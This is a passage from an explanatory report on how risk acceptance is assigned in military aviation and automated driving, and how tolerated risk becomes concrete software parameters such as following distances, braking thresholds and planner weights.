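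*RA1210 Issue 9* sets out two further safeguards for British military aviation. If a risk to life might cause wider public concern, nobody below the senior duty holder should hold it, and the Secretary of State should hear of it before the senior duty holder accepts it. New duty holders should also review every risk to life they inherit and satisfy themselves that it is tolerable.

Naming individuals has not removed all confusion. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA annual assurance report April 2023 to March 2024* found that leadership roles at the top of the ministry were unclear, with two senior officials sharing overlapping responsibility for safety. It also found that organisations were conflating risk to life with corporate risk, which could undermine duty holding. A duty holder who sees a possible death and a delayed programme listed in the same register may start trading one against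 the other. The ministry has since revised its rules.

### Machines that operate themselves

The Royal Navy traditionally divides the evidence for a duty holder into two parts. Equipment authorities show that a ship or weapon is "safe to operate", and training authorities ensure that its crew can "operate safely". The commanding officer is responsible for the combination. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, compare this to the rules for British roads, where a car needs a test certificate and its driver needs a licence.

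The division stops working when software makes the decisions. *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a handgun. Certificates cover the gun's design and maintenance, and training prepares the soldier to judge when to fire. If an AI system inside the weapon decides when to fire, that judgement becomes part of the equipment. The equipment authority's usual methods cannot assess learned behaviour that is hard to predict, and the training authority knows how to train people but not how to validate a program's training data. A duty holder could receive both approvals and still have no evidence about the most important decision, which is when to fire.

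Spayne and colleagues also imagine a fire aboard a warship run by an AI system. The system estimates that the engineers in a machinery space can neither escape nor put out the fire before it reaches a leaking fuel valve. It seals the compartment and releases a gas that removes the oxygen, which kills the engineers but saves the ship. A chief engineer would have answered for this decision, or for a different one. When the software decides, the nearest equivalent is the duty holder who approved the system, perhaps years earlier and without having thought of this fire.

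One proposal is to add a third form of approval, "safe to operate itself safely". Specialists would examine the training data, the software, the operating environment and the other systems nearby. The machine would first receive interim approval for one environment, and full approval only after a long record of reliable service. The navy could withdraw either approval at any time. An early step would be to check whether the task needs autonomy at all, since the checks may cost more than a human crew.

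The proposal is preliminary. It comes from doctoral research with 20 interviews, and the group was still validating it with duty holders, engineers and others when it described the method. Most of the interviewees confused automated systems with autonomous ones, which is worrying if officials with the same misconception are accepting the risk. Even with interim approval, a duty holder would still face the hardest decision, which is whether to accept the risk before the machine has a record of service.

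### Manufacturers and governments

American law leaves car manufacturers much of the decision about how much residual risk to accept. *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024) explains that manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The federal regulator mostly acts afterwards, by monitoring data and seeking recalls when evidence of unreasonable risk emerges. Some states, such as California, evaluate automated vehicles somewhat more thoroughly, and states can regulate passenger safety in commercial services such as taxis.

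D'Agostino and colleagues consider having the federal government write new standards for automated vehicles, or having a federal or state authority require safety cases. In the nuclear and maritime industries, independent bodies review safety cases and advise the people who decide. If cars were handled the same way, the manufacturer would argue that its vehicle is safe enough, and someone else would decide whether to accept that argument.

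The European Union already separates these roles. A manufacturer applies to a national approval authority, which examines the safety documentation and has the vehicle tested. The manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria, but the authority can refuse approval if it finds the criteria or the evidence inadequate. Member states can also regulate where and how fully automated vehicles operate, so a car with European approval may still need local permission to carry passengers.

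The UN regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, extends this approach to more countries. Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a regulator in one country can accept a risk that people in another will bear. A parallel UN agreement accommodates countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State authorises a vehicle, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives itself. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. How safe the vehicle must be depends on a statement of safety principles, which the Secretary of State must prepare in consultation with representatives of industry, road users and road safety groups. The government began gathering evidence for the statement in June 2025 and planned to bring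 the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

Under a separate British law, the insurer compensates a person injured by a car that was driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim therefore does not first have to show which company made the wrong decision. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information or give information that is false or misleading, with heavier penalties if this leads to a death or serious injury.

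| Arrangement | Who accepts the risk | Main evidence | Who can object beforehand | Who answers if the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence | Official whose seniority matches the risk level | Hazard analysis | Users' representative, for serious and high risks | The accepting official, within the department |
| UK defence | Named duty holder | Safety case and evidence of training | Duty holders and suppliers, by referring risks upwards | The duty holder, and the ministry as employer |
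| US cars | Mainly the manufacturer | The manufacturer's own tests | State authorities, in some states | The manufacturer, through recalls and lawsuits |
| EU cars | National approval authority | Manufacturer's documentation, audits and tests | Member states, over local operation | The manufacturer, and whoever else national law makes liable |
| UK Act of 2024 | Secretary of State | Evidence that the vehicle meets the safety test | Groups consulted on the principles | The insurer first, then the responsible company |

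### Whose risk a company has to judge

The EU's AI Act requires risk management for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 9(5), the measures must bring the residual risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgement, but the provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name) has to run the risk management process, so in practice it makes the first judgement about a risk that other people will bear. Cars come mostly under their own approval rules, so the article does not directly govern robotaxis.

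Technical standards influence how a provider makes this judgement. A provider that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised for the Act is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO 31000, the main international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually those of the organisation managing the risk. The international guidance on AI risk management builds on ISO 31000.

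The two definitions of risk can lead to different decisions. Suppose a company's screening software wrongly rejects some disabled job applicants, who are unlikely to find out or complain. The risk to the company's objectives may be small, and its managers could accept it, but the rejected applicants have still lost the chance of a job. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre argued in 2023 that this made the existing international guidance unsuitable for the Act, and European standards bodies set out to write their own standard.

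A company may adopt the protection of outsiders as one of its objectives, as defenders of the broader definition can point out, but the affected people then depend on the company to choose this objective and give it enough weight. The British defence inspectors' complaint about mixing risk to life with corporate risk suggests that even an organisation with strict duties towards its own people may fail to keep the two apart.

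### How Waymo approves a software release

American robotaxi companies internally make many of the decisions to accept residual risk. In 2025 Waymo published guidelines for approving a new version of its driving software. They treat approval as an assessment of the residual risk of putting the new version into service. Reviewers examine the version against twelve criteria, including predicted collisions, performance in collision avoidance tests, cybersecurity and compliance with traffic rules.

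Because there are several criteria, a version that reduces total predicted collisions could still fail if it behaves badly in a rare but severe situation. Waymo's own managers make the decision.

American defence rules would require someone who represents the people exposed to a serious risk, and who is at the same level as the person accepting it, to agree to it. Waymo's process has no equivalent for pedestrians. A company could create one, for example by giving an independent safety officer a veto, but it would still appoint and pay that person. Uber lacked even this separation in 2018, since its head of operations was also its safety manager. Waymo's published criteria are an improvement because outsiders can at least learn from them what questions to ask.

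### San Francisco against its state regulator

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's transport agencies wanted a more gradual expansion, and its fire department had recorded more than 50 incidents that year in which robotaxis interfered with its work, for instance by blocking fire engines or driving into emergency scenes.

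The two sides were partly worried about different harms. The companies cited their crash records, while the fire department feared that a blocked fire engine would reach a burning building or a patient too late. A death caused by such a delay would not appear in the crash record of the car that blocked the road.

San Francisco could object to the expansion but could not block it, because the city issued neither of the required permits. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a car may drive without a human, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers for rides. John Reynolds, a commissioner and former lawyer for Cruise, said that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but that he believed in their potential to improve safety. By approving the expansion without that data, the majority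 in effect required the city to show that it was too dangerous. The commission could have refused on the same evidence if it had placed the burden of proof on the companies.

Less than three months later, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. The suspension showed that a second regulator with its own powers could reverse the practical effect of the commission's vote. It did not settle the earlier argument about blocked fire engines, which had nothing to do with the crash.

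Britain has given local authorities more influence over such services. Under the 2024 Act, the national authority must get the consent of the local taxi licensing authority before it can issue a permit for an automated service that resembles a taxi, and it must consult the emergency services. San Francisco would have had a veto under such a law, which might have protected its residents better or made them wait longer for a safer form of transport.

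### The observer in Aurora's trucks

Aurora, an American developer of automated trucks, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Texas did not then require a permit, so Aurora relied on its own safety case. Within weeks PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the trucks contained prototype parts.

Aurora disagreed, saying its testing and safety case showed the trucks could operate safely without anyone in the driver's seat, but it respected the request of a long-standing partner. It moved an observer, who had been riding in the back on some trips, to the front. The software remained responsible for all the driving, including finding a safe place to stop if something went wrong.

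Aurora needed trucks and PACCAR's continued cooperation, which gave PACCAR influence even though it was not a regulator and could not withdraw anyone's permission to use the road. The dispute stayed among managers and operators, but it changed how the trucks ran without any authority requiring it.

It is less clear how much the change improved safety. An observer who never drives cannot reduce risk the way a safety driver is meant to. The observer might notice a fault or help after a breakdown, but would also be exposed to any crash. PACCAR may have known something about the prototype parts that justified the precaution, or it may have worried about its own liability or reputation. The reason it gave publicly is consistent with either explanation.

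### One decision-maker or several

These disputes can be read as an argument for dividing authority, because a second review can catch what the first one missed. The motor vehicle department could act against Cruise even though another regulator had approved its expansion, and PACCAR could question a safety case that Aurora had accepted.

The benefit depends on how carefully each party works. Suppose one reviewer catches 80 per cent of dangerous software releases and misses 20 per cent. If two such reviewers work independently and either can block a release, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. Now suppose that each becomes less careful because the other is also checking, and catches only half. Together they will miss 25 per cent, which is worse than one careful reviewer. If each catches a proportion *p*, two reviewers do better than one who catches 80 per cent only when

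(1 − p)² < 0.2

This requires each reviewer to catch more than about 55 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same test data from the same company, an error in the data may mislead them both, and the second review will add less than calculated. More vetoes also delay more safe releases. If each reviewer wrongly blocks one safe release in ten, two independent reviewers will together block 19 per cent of them.

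Several reviewers can all fail, as they did with the Nimrod. BAE Systems prepared the aircraft's safety case, the ministry's project team accepted it, and QinetiQ, another defence company, acted as independent adviser. The review of the crash found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. It criticised all three organisations and described a widespread assumption that the aircraft must be safe because it had flown for decades. State and federal authorities left a similar gap in the oversight of Uber's tests in Arizona.

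*Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) connects such failures to the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of working out who is responsible when many people contribute to a result. In one of its examples, engineers train a car to recognise road signs using a public database of over 100,000 images. Some labels are wrong, and the car misses a stop sign and crashes. The database's creators never meant it for safety-critical use, and the engineers could not check every image by hand. Each group might have assumed that the other would deal with the errors.

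Ryan Conmy and colleagues propose naming roles and their duties in the safety case. They found that an established hazard analysis method would have missed several of the roles that contributed to the Tempe crash, because such methods focus on technical failures. A safety case with explicit roles might have identified who was supposed to check that drivers were watching the road, and what evidence showed that the check worked. The safety case would not have given that person the time or authority to act, which is why British duty holders are also supposed to have money and the power to stop an activity.

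Someone must also choose who gets a say. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for robots that continue to learn after their designers have finished. Not everyone affected by a robot can help choose the values that guide it, so whoever chooses may fail to represent some of them. Van Lier and colleagues argue that the remaining risk is acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment. Dividing authority helps keep the risk open to reassessment if another party can reopen the decision, as PACCAR did, but it does little for people who have neither a vote nor influence over the company.

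On this evidence, the stronger arrangement gives each reviewer a distinct question and separate evidence, and makes one named person responsible for the final decision to accept the risk. US defence practice comes close to this for serious and high risks. In California, two agencies each issued a permit, but nobody had to accept the combined risk to people waiting for a fire engine.

### Why a company may avoid writing down a number

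Someone who accepts a risk openly also creates evidence that lawyers can use later. In American product liability cases, injured people can often obtain a company's internal documents. If a memo states that one death per ten million hours is tolerable, lawyers could present it in court in a case about someone who died.

The best-known warning to companies is the case of the Ford Pinto, a small car from the 1970s whose fuel tank could catch fire after a rear-end collision. An internal Ford analysis compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of the lives saved, using $200,000 for each death. It became a symbol of corporate callousness, and the public largely remembered it as a decision to let Pinto drivers die in fires. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991 that the analysis dealt with leaks when cars roll over, covered vehicles across the industry, and was written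 for the federal regulator, which had supplied the $200,000 figure.

In an experiment published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi asked several hundred people eligible for jury service to judge hypothetical cases against companies. They tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives the measure would save. Using a higher value for each life did not protect the company and could increase the damages. If real juries behave this way, a company that analyses its risks honestly may be worse off in court than one that does no analysis.

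These cases were invented and did not involve automated vehicles. They show a reason for companies to avoid recording a number, but not how many developers of automated cars do so. Keeping records can also help a company legally. Some American courts decide whether a product is defective by weighing its danger against its usefulness, and to defend its design, a company may need a record of the alternatives it considered. Ryan Conmy and colleagues note that a safety case can sometimes give some protection against blame.

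A developer's incentive to state tolerable risk as a number also depends on who has to approve the system. A manufacturer seeking European approval must define acceptance criteria and show them to the authority, and an American military programme must document the numerical definitions of probability behind its risk assessments. An American robotaxi company has no general federal duty to publish such a number. It can promise an "absence of unreasonable risk", which is easier to defend in court than a stated number of deaths. Its engineers still build some tolerated risk into the software, whether or not anyone has written down how much.

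## How a tolerated risk becomes a specification of behaviour

To apply a tolerable risk such as "one death per ten million hours", a car's software needs specific values for the level of rain at which to stop taking passengers, the probability at which to brake, and the distance to keep from the car in front. Each value makes some kind of harm a little more or less likely, and often moves the risk from one group of people to another.

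### Limits on where and when the car drives

Narrowing the operational design domain is often the quickest way to lower risk, because nobody has to improve the car's driving. The invented fleet of 1,000 robotaxis causes two deaths per ten million hours. Suppose it spends a tenth of its hours in heavy rain, where it causes 11 deaths per ten million hours, and causes only one per ten million hours the rest of the time:

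0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2

If the company parks its cars in heavy rain, the rate falls to one death per ten million hours, and the fleet meets the European indicative target that it had missed. But the company loses a tenth of its driving hours, probably the hours when people most want a taxi.

Somebody then has to define heavy rain. A regulator may have a weather forecast in mind, but the engineer needs something the car can measure, such as how far its lidar can detect objects. The fleet operator will want the cars to be allowed to drive in as much rain as the test results support. Rain can begin during a journey, so a strict limit means some cars will have to end trips with passengers on board.

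### Dividing a target among components

Under ISO 26262, engineers turn each serious hazard into a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "the car shall not brake hard without cause". The goal inherits the hazard's integrity level, and engineers pass that level down to every component that could violate the goal.

If the goal includes a number, they can divide that too. Out of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, they might allow 6 × 10⁻⁸ for perception, 3 × 10⁻⁸ for planning and 1 × 10⁻⁸ for the brakes and steering. A sensor supplier benefits from a larger share for perception, because a looser target is cheaper to meet, but another supplier then has to meet a stricter one.

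In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, put the death rate from human driving at 10⁻⁶ per hour. They assumed that society would accept only a thousandth of this rate from machines, or 10⁻⁹, a far stricter limit than the survey respondents in Tianjin had demanded. Test drives could not realistically confirm such a low rate, because they would have to cover about 30 billion miles.

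The Mobileye team's alternative relies on sensing subsystems that fail independently. If each of two subsystems makes a dangerous error once in 32,000 hours, both will do so in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Engineers can check each subsystem's error rate against recorded data, and the team estimated that they would need on the order of 100,000 hours of it.

The saving disappears if the errors are not independent. If fog or another shared cause makes one error in a hundred affect both subsystems at once, the joint error rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 300 times the target.

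### When to brake

Braking software has to act on uncertain evidence. Let p be the probability that an object is a real hazard, M the harm from failing to brake for a real hazard, and F the harm from braking for nothing. Braking does less expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, so the car should brake when

p > F / (M + F)

If a missed hazard counts as 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car brakes whenever the probability of a hazard is above 1 per cent. If it counts as nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if twice as bad, 33 per cent. In the example from *Mind the Gaps*, the software gave an object a 26 per cent chance of being a person. The car would brake for that object under either of the lower thresholds, but not under the 33 per cent one.

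A fleet operator that wants a smooth ride has reason to prefer a higher threshold, while pedestrians would prefer a lower one. People in the car behind could side with the operator, because a sudden stop may injure them.

Engineers can soften the choice by programming the car to brake gently on weak evidence and harder as the evidence grows. They can also let the software wait for more camera frames, but at 20 metres per second each tenth of a second of waiting leaves two metres less in which to stop. In Tempe, Uber's software suppressed emergency braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 20 metres.

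### The safe following distance

The Mobileye team's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It formalises five common-sense rules, such as "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken".

To avoid hitting someone from behind, a car needs a gap large enough to stop in if the car ahead brakes suddenly. RSS defines the smallest safe gap as

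d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative, where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars,
- ρ is the rear car's response time,
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time,
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will apply afterwards,
- b_max is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car.

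The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The formula then subtracts the front car's braking distance. The gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so if the rear car has enough room at both moments, it has enough throughout.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) and b_max is 8 m/s². A cautious and an assertive engineer might choose these values for the rear car:

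| | Cautious | Assertive |
|---|---|---|
| Response time, ρ | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Acceleration during the response, a | 3 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Least braking afterwards, b_min | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Safe gap, d | 63 m | 22 m |
| Cars per lane per hour | About 1,060 | About 2,670 |

The cautious gap is 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres, and the assertive gap is 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres. The flow is 3,600 × 20 / (d + 5), assuming that every car in the lane is five metres long and keeps a gap of exactly d metres.

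The cautious values benefit the people in both cars, because the rear car can react slowly, brake gently and still stop in time. The fleet operator's trips are slower, because other drivers will cut into a 63-metre gap and the car will have to drop back each time. A road authority would also lose road capacity if many cars drove this way.

The assertive values give the operator faster trips and the authority a lane that carries two and a half times as many cars. If the rear car reacts more slowly or brakes less well than its manufacturer expected, the people in the car ahead share the consequences. Passengers and anyone following closely would also feel harder stops. UN rules for automated lane keeping, quoted in an overview for the engineering association IEEE (2022), treat any demand for braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and the assertive car needs 6 m/s² just to respond properly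 to an unsafe gap.

Engineers can test how quickly their own car reacts and how hard it brakes, but b_max is an assumption about other people's cars. The overview also quotes a German rule that lets developers assume the vehicle ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using 10 m/s² instead of 8 adds five metres to each gap. If the assertive car keeps its 22-metre gap and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², the worst case is a collision at nearly 8 m/s, or about 17 mph.

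RSS holds a driver responsible for a crash if the driver failed to respond properly once the gap had become unsafe. In this example the rear car kept the required gap and braked as required, so it would not be responsible. A manufacturer therefore has two reasons to want a low b_max: its cars can drive closer together, and fewer crashes will count as their fault. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, a 2023 review by Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, reports the criticism that RSS is about not causing accidents rather than avoiding them altogether. The criticism is only partly fair, because the fifth RSS rule requires a car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

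A very high b_max would also fail, because in the extreme case a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as already stopped, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argued that regulation should set the parameters, with different values for human drivers and for wet or icy roads where appropriate.

### What IEEE 2846 fixes and leaves open

In January 2022, IEEE described the UN and German braking figures as the only assumptions of this kind in regulation. It published its own standard, IEEE 2846, that April. The standard covers common situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching someone on a crossing, and lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer must make in each. When a car follows another, the developer must assume a maximum for how hard the vehicle ahead brakes. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the assumptions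 include a maximum speed and a maximum response time.

The standard gives these maximums as symbols, without values. They must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate.

This leaves developers a lot of freedom, as IEEE's review of research on pedestrians shows. In one study, people on a crosswalk averaged 1.5 m/s. In another, the fastest jaywalker reached 4.6 m/s, and the highest figure in the review is 12.4 m/s, roughly the top speed of a champion sprinter. In two seconds, these speeds would take a person about 3, 9 and 25 metres. A developer who assumes 1.5 m/s can let the car ignore most people on the pavement, but one who assumes 12.4 m/s would have to make it slow down for almost everyone in sight.

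The standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, according to the IEEE working group's web page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*. A developer can therefore make all the required assumptions about pedestrians and still build a car that fails to detect one. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard has no procedure for assessing conformity, does not prescribe the car's own behaviour, and does not guarantee that conforming cars are safe around each other. For example, one company might build cars that can brake at 9.5 m/s² while another assumes that nobody brakes harder than 8 m/s². The second company's cars could run into the first company's, even if both companies followed the standard.

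IEEE has since published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, which includes approaches to finding suitable values, and has completed an amendment to the standard, IEEE 2846a-2025. Developers can also look at how people drive. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derived numerical limits for four situations from recorded traffic. Such data can show how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², but someone still has to decide how rare an event must be before the car may ignore it. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that IEEE 2846 leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers.

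Developers who follow this standard have to make their assumptions explicit, so a regulator can ask about them, but how much risk the developers accept depends on the values they choose. IEEE's claim in its overview that only this standard provides "a framework for acceptable risk" is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

### Weighted costs and their exchange rate

A car's motion planner is the software that repeatedly chooses its path and speed. Many planners give each possible path a cost, which is a weighted sum of things to avoid, and choose the path with the lowest total. A very simple planner might use

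J = T + W × P

where T is the delay in seconds, P is the probability of killing someone, and W is a weight.

Suppose that overtaking a cyclist now instead of waiting would save 10 seconds and add a one in ten million chance of killing her. If W is 5 × 10⁷, the added risk counts for 5 points, less than the 10 points for waiting, so the car overtakes. If W is 7.2 × 10⁸, the risk counts for 72 points and the car waits.

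W is therefore the number of seconds of delay that the planner treats as equal to one death. A weight of 5 × 10⁷ equates one death with about 13,900 hours of delay. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth £10, the weight implies a value of £139,000 per life. The higher weight corresponds to £2 million per life, the value in the earlier example of the extra sensor.

The planning software in real cars may have no term for deaths. Engineers might instead penalise closeness to obstacles, sharp steering and lost time, and adjust the weights until the car drives as they want. The exchange rate between time and lives is then implicit, though one could estimate it from the risks the car takes to save time. A manager who would never sign a memo valuing a life at £139,000 might approve tuning parameters that imply the same value.

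Weighted costs have practical advantages. The car can give up a few centimetres of clearance to avoid a long delay, and small changes in the situation usually change the costs only slightly.

### Ranked rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) replace much of this weighting with priorities. They developed the method at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the supplier Aptiv. Each rule scores an outcome by how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules, some or all of which engineers have ranked against one another. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it violates less.

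In one of their examples, an obstacle partly blocks the lane and the car has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves its lane | Passes or stops too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c: cross the line | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d: cross the line with a wider swing | No | Yes | No | Longest |

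Suppose that getting past the obstacle is the most important rule and a short path the least important. The car then chooses path b if staying in the lane ranks above keeping clear of the obstacle, and path c if that order is reversed. nuTonomy's engineers ran their planner with each ranking, and it produced these two manoeuvres around a stationary vehicle. Path c would be safer for a delivery driver standing next to that vehicle, while path b would be safer for anyone coming the other way.

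Engineers can also leave the two rules unranked. Paths b and c are then incomparable, and whoever builds the planner can choose either. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a specification can fix what matters and leave the rest open.

A ranking can also put a company's liability above the severity of a crash. In another test, the planner detected two vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When the engineers treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down before impact. When they ranked collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed. This ranking may help the company in court, but it makes this crash more severe. One argument for it is that other drivers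 can predict a car that stays in its lane.

Under a strict ranking of rules, any improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it, a weakness that weighted costs avoid. If the highest rule were to minimise the probability of injury, the car would never set off, because every trip carries some risk. Engineers can prevent this with a threshold, such as a minimum clearance beyond which extra distance no longer counts. The tolerated risk then depends on the threshold instead of a weight, which makes it easier for a regulator to find and check. Engineers may still use weights to combine rules of equal rank.

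Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's own software used about 15 rules and estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They put human safety at the top and considered every other priority open to discussion. They thought the important priorities on safety and liability should become part of national and global regulation after public debate, rather than being chosen by engineers, and that manufacturers could decide the rest.

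### Planners that divide risk between road users

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that compares the risk to one person with the risk to another, which the weighted and ranked examples so far do not. For every possible path, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected harm to each road user. It avoids any path above a "maximum acceptable risk" unless there is no alternative, and compares the remaining paths by risk, comfort and progress.

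The risk part of the cost function combines four principles. The Bayes principle favours the lowest average risk, and the equality principle favours the smallest differences between people's risks. The maximin principle favours limiting the worst possible harm, however unlikely. The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk of people who created the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules.

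A simple case with only the first two principles shows what the weights do. Suppose the car can take one of two paths past a cyclist, with these risks in arbitrary units:

| | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Path 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |

If the average has a weight of 1 and the difference a weight of w, the weighted sum is 3 + 4w for path 1 and 3.5 + w for path 2. The car takes the path with the lower sum, which is path 1 if w is below one sixth and path 2 if it is above. The engineer has to choose a value for w, and the passenger would prefer a low one and the cyclist a high one.

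The responsibility principle could be even more controversial. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that it might discourage people from stepping in front of a car just because they know it will stop. However, the planner might give less weight to the risk to a child who runs into the road, unless its designers set the child's responsibility to zero. The planner never completely disregards the risk to a responsible person.

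Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) point in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* to a debate over whether the 2022 planner takes some of its ethical principles out of context, and whether those principles can conflict. They also object that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may detect that there is enough room, while the other driver does not know the car is there.

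Researchers used 683 simulated traffic scenarios to test planners that minimise risk to the car, risk to everyone else, or the average of the two. Compared with the planner that minimised only the car's risk, the one that used the average reduced risk to other road users by 8 to 22 per cent and raised risk to the car by 7 to 9 per cent. The planner that minimised only other people's risk had the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car.

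The results suggest that a car can protect other people with only a modest increase in risk to its passengers. However, the other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other road users were about its movements. The equal weighting is also a choice, and a fleet operator that adopted it would have to sell rides in a car that accepts more risk for its passengers than it needs to.

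The planner that used the average also drove more cautiously when other people would have found its movements hard to predict. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) addresses the same concern by specifying what other road users may reasonably expect from the car, whereas IEEE 2846 covers only what the car may expect from them.

### Where to stop when something fails

A self-driving car has to reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside, if a sensor fails or the weather goes beyond the car's limits. The car may have to choose between stopping in its lane, pulling over, and driving on slowly to a better place, although the word "minimal" implies one safest choice.

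Suppose a sensor fails on a busy road with no hard shoulder. The car could stop in its lane and wait 20 minutes for help, or drive for one minute with weaker sensing to a side street. Driving on is safer if a minute of impaired driving is less than 20 times as dangerous as a minute stopped in the lane.

Even if everyone accepts this estimate, they may disagree about what the car should do. A stationary car mainly endangers its passengers and drivers approaching from behind. Driving on with a failed sensor puts more of the risk on pedestrians whom the car may not detect. The fire department may care most about keeping the lane clear, which neither estimate includes. Pulling over also carries risk. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco was pulling over at the time.

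The fleet operator can change the comparison by paying to keep staff close enough to reach a stranded car in five minutes. Stopping in the lane would then be safer whenever a minute of impaired driving was more than five times as dangerous as a minute of waiting. A specification that simply says "stop" or "pull over" therefore depends on how much the operator spends on roadside help.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* describes designs in which a separate supervisory layer takes over when the main software fails. Someone has to specify how serious a failure must be before this layer intervenes. If it intervenes for every minor fault, it will strand passengers and block roads, but if it waits too long, it will leave a damaged system in control.

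### When the engineer's default becomes policy

Regulators and managers often leave these values to the people below them. Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that the balance between safety, efficiency and ethics is currently left mainly to the car's designer. If nobody in the company decides either, an engineer still has to enter a value, because the software needs one to run.

The engineer might take a value from an earlier project or an example in a research paper, or choose one that gives a smooth ride on the test track. Once the cars are in service, that value is the company's policy, and in effect the city's policy too. A human driver who follows too closely endangers the people nearby, but the hypothetical robotaxi fleet would drive that way for 7.3 million hours a year.

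Some defaults come from other drivers. Censi and colleagues suggest that a car could learn values such as its minimum clearance from data, to adapt to the local driving culture, as long as the safety rules keep the highest priority. But if local drivers habitually pass cyclists too closely, the car may learn to do the same, although no authority has decided that this is acceptable.

An engineer's default can be better than a manager's choice, because the engineer may understand the car's limits better than anyone else and may be more cautious than a manager who wants faster trips. But the engineer usually has no authority to accept risk on behalf of other people. Under American defence rules, a named official would have to formally accept a risk of death. A following distance in a configuration file may never reach such an official, because nobody has recognised it as a decision about risk.

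A company can reduce this problem by recording who chose each value, why, and who bears the risk. Not every value needs to go to senior management or a regulator. Engineers can usually decide how fast the car takes a bend on an empty road, if the car remains well within its limits. But someone with the authority to accept the risk should decide how closely it passes a cyclist, because a closer pass saves the passenger time but makes the cyclist less safe.

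### Formal specification and its limits

A formal specification states required behaviour in mathematics or logic, so that software can check a design against it. A rule about distance, for example, might require that

distance(car, obstacle) ≥ d_min at all times.

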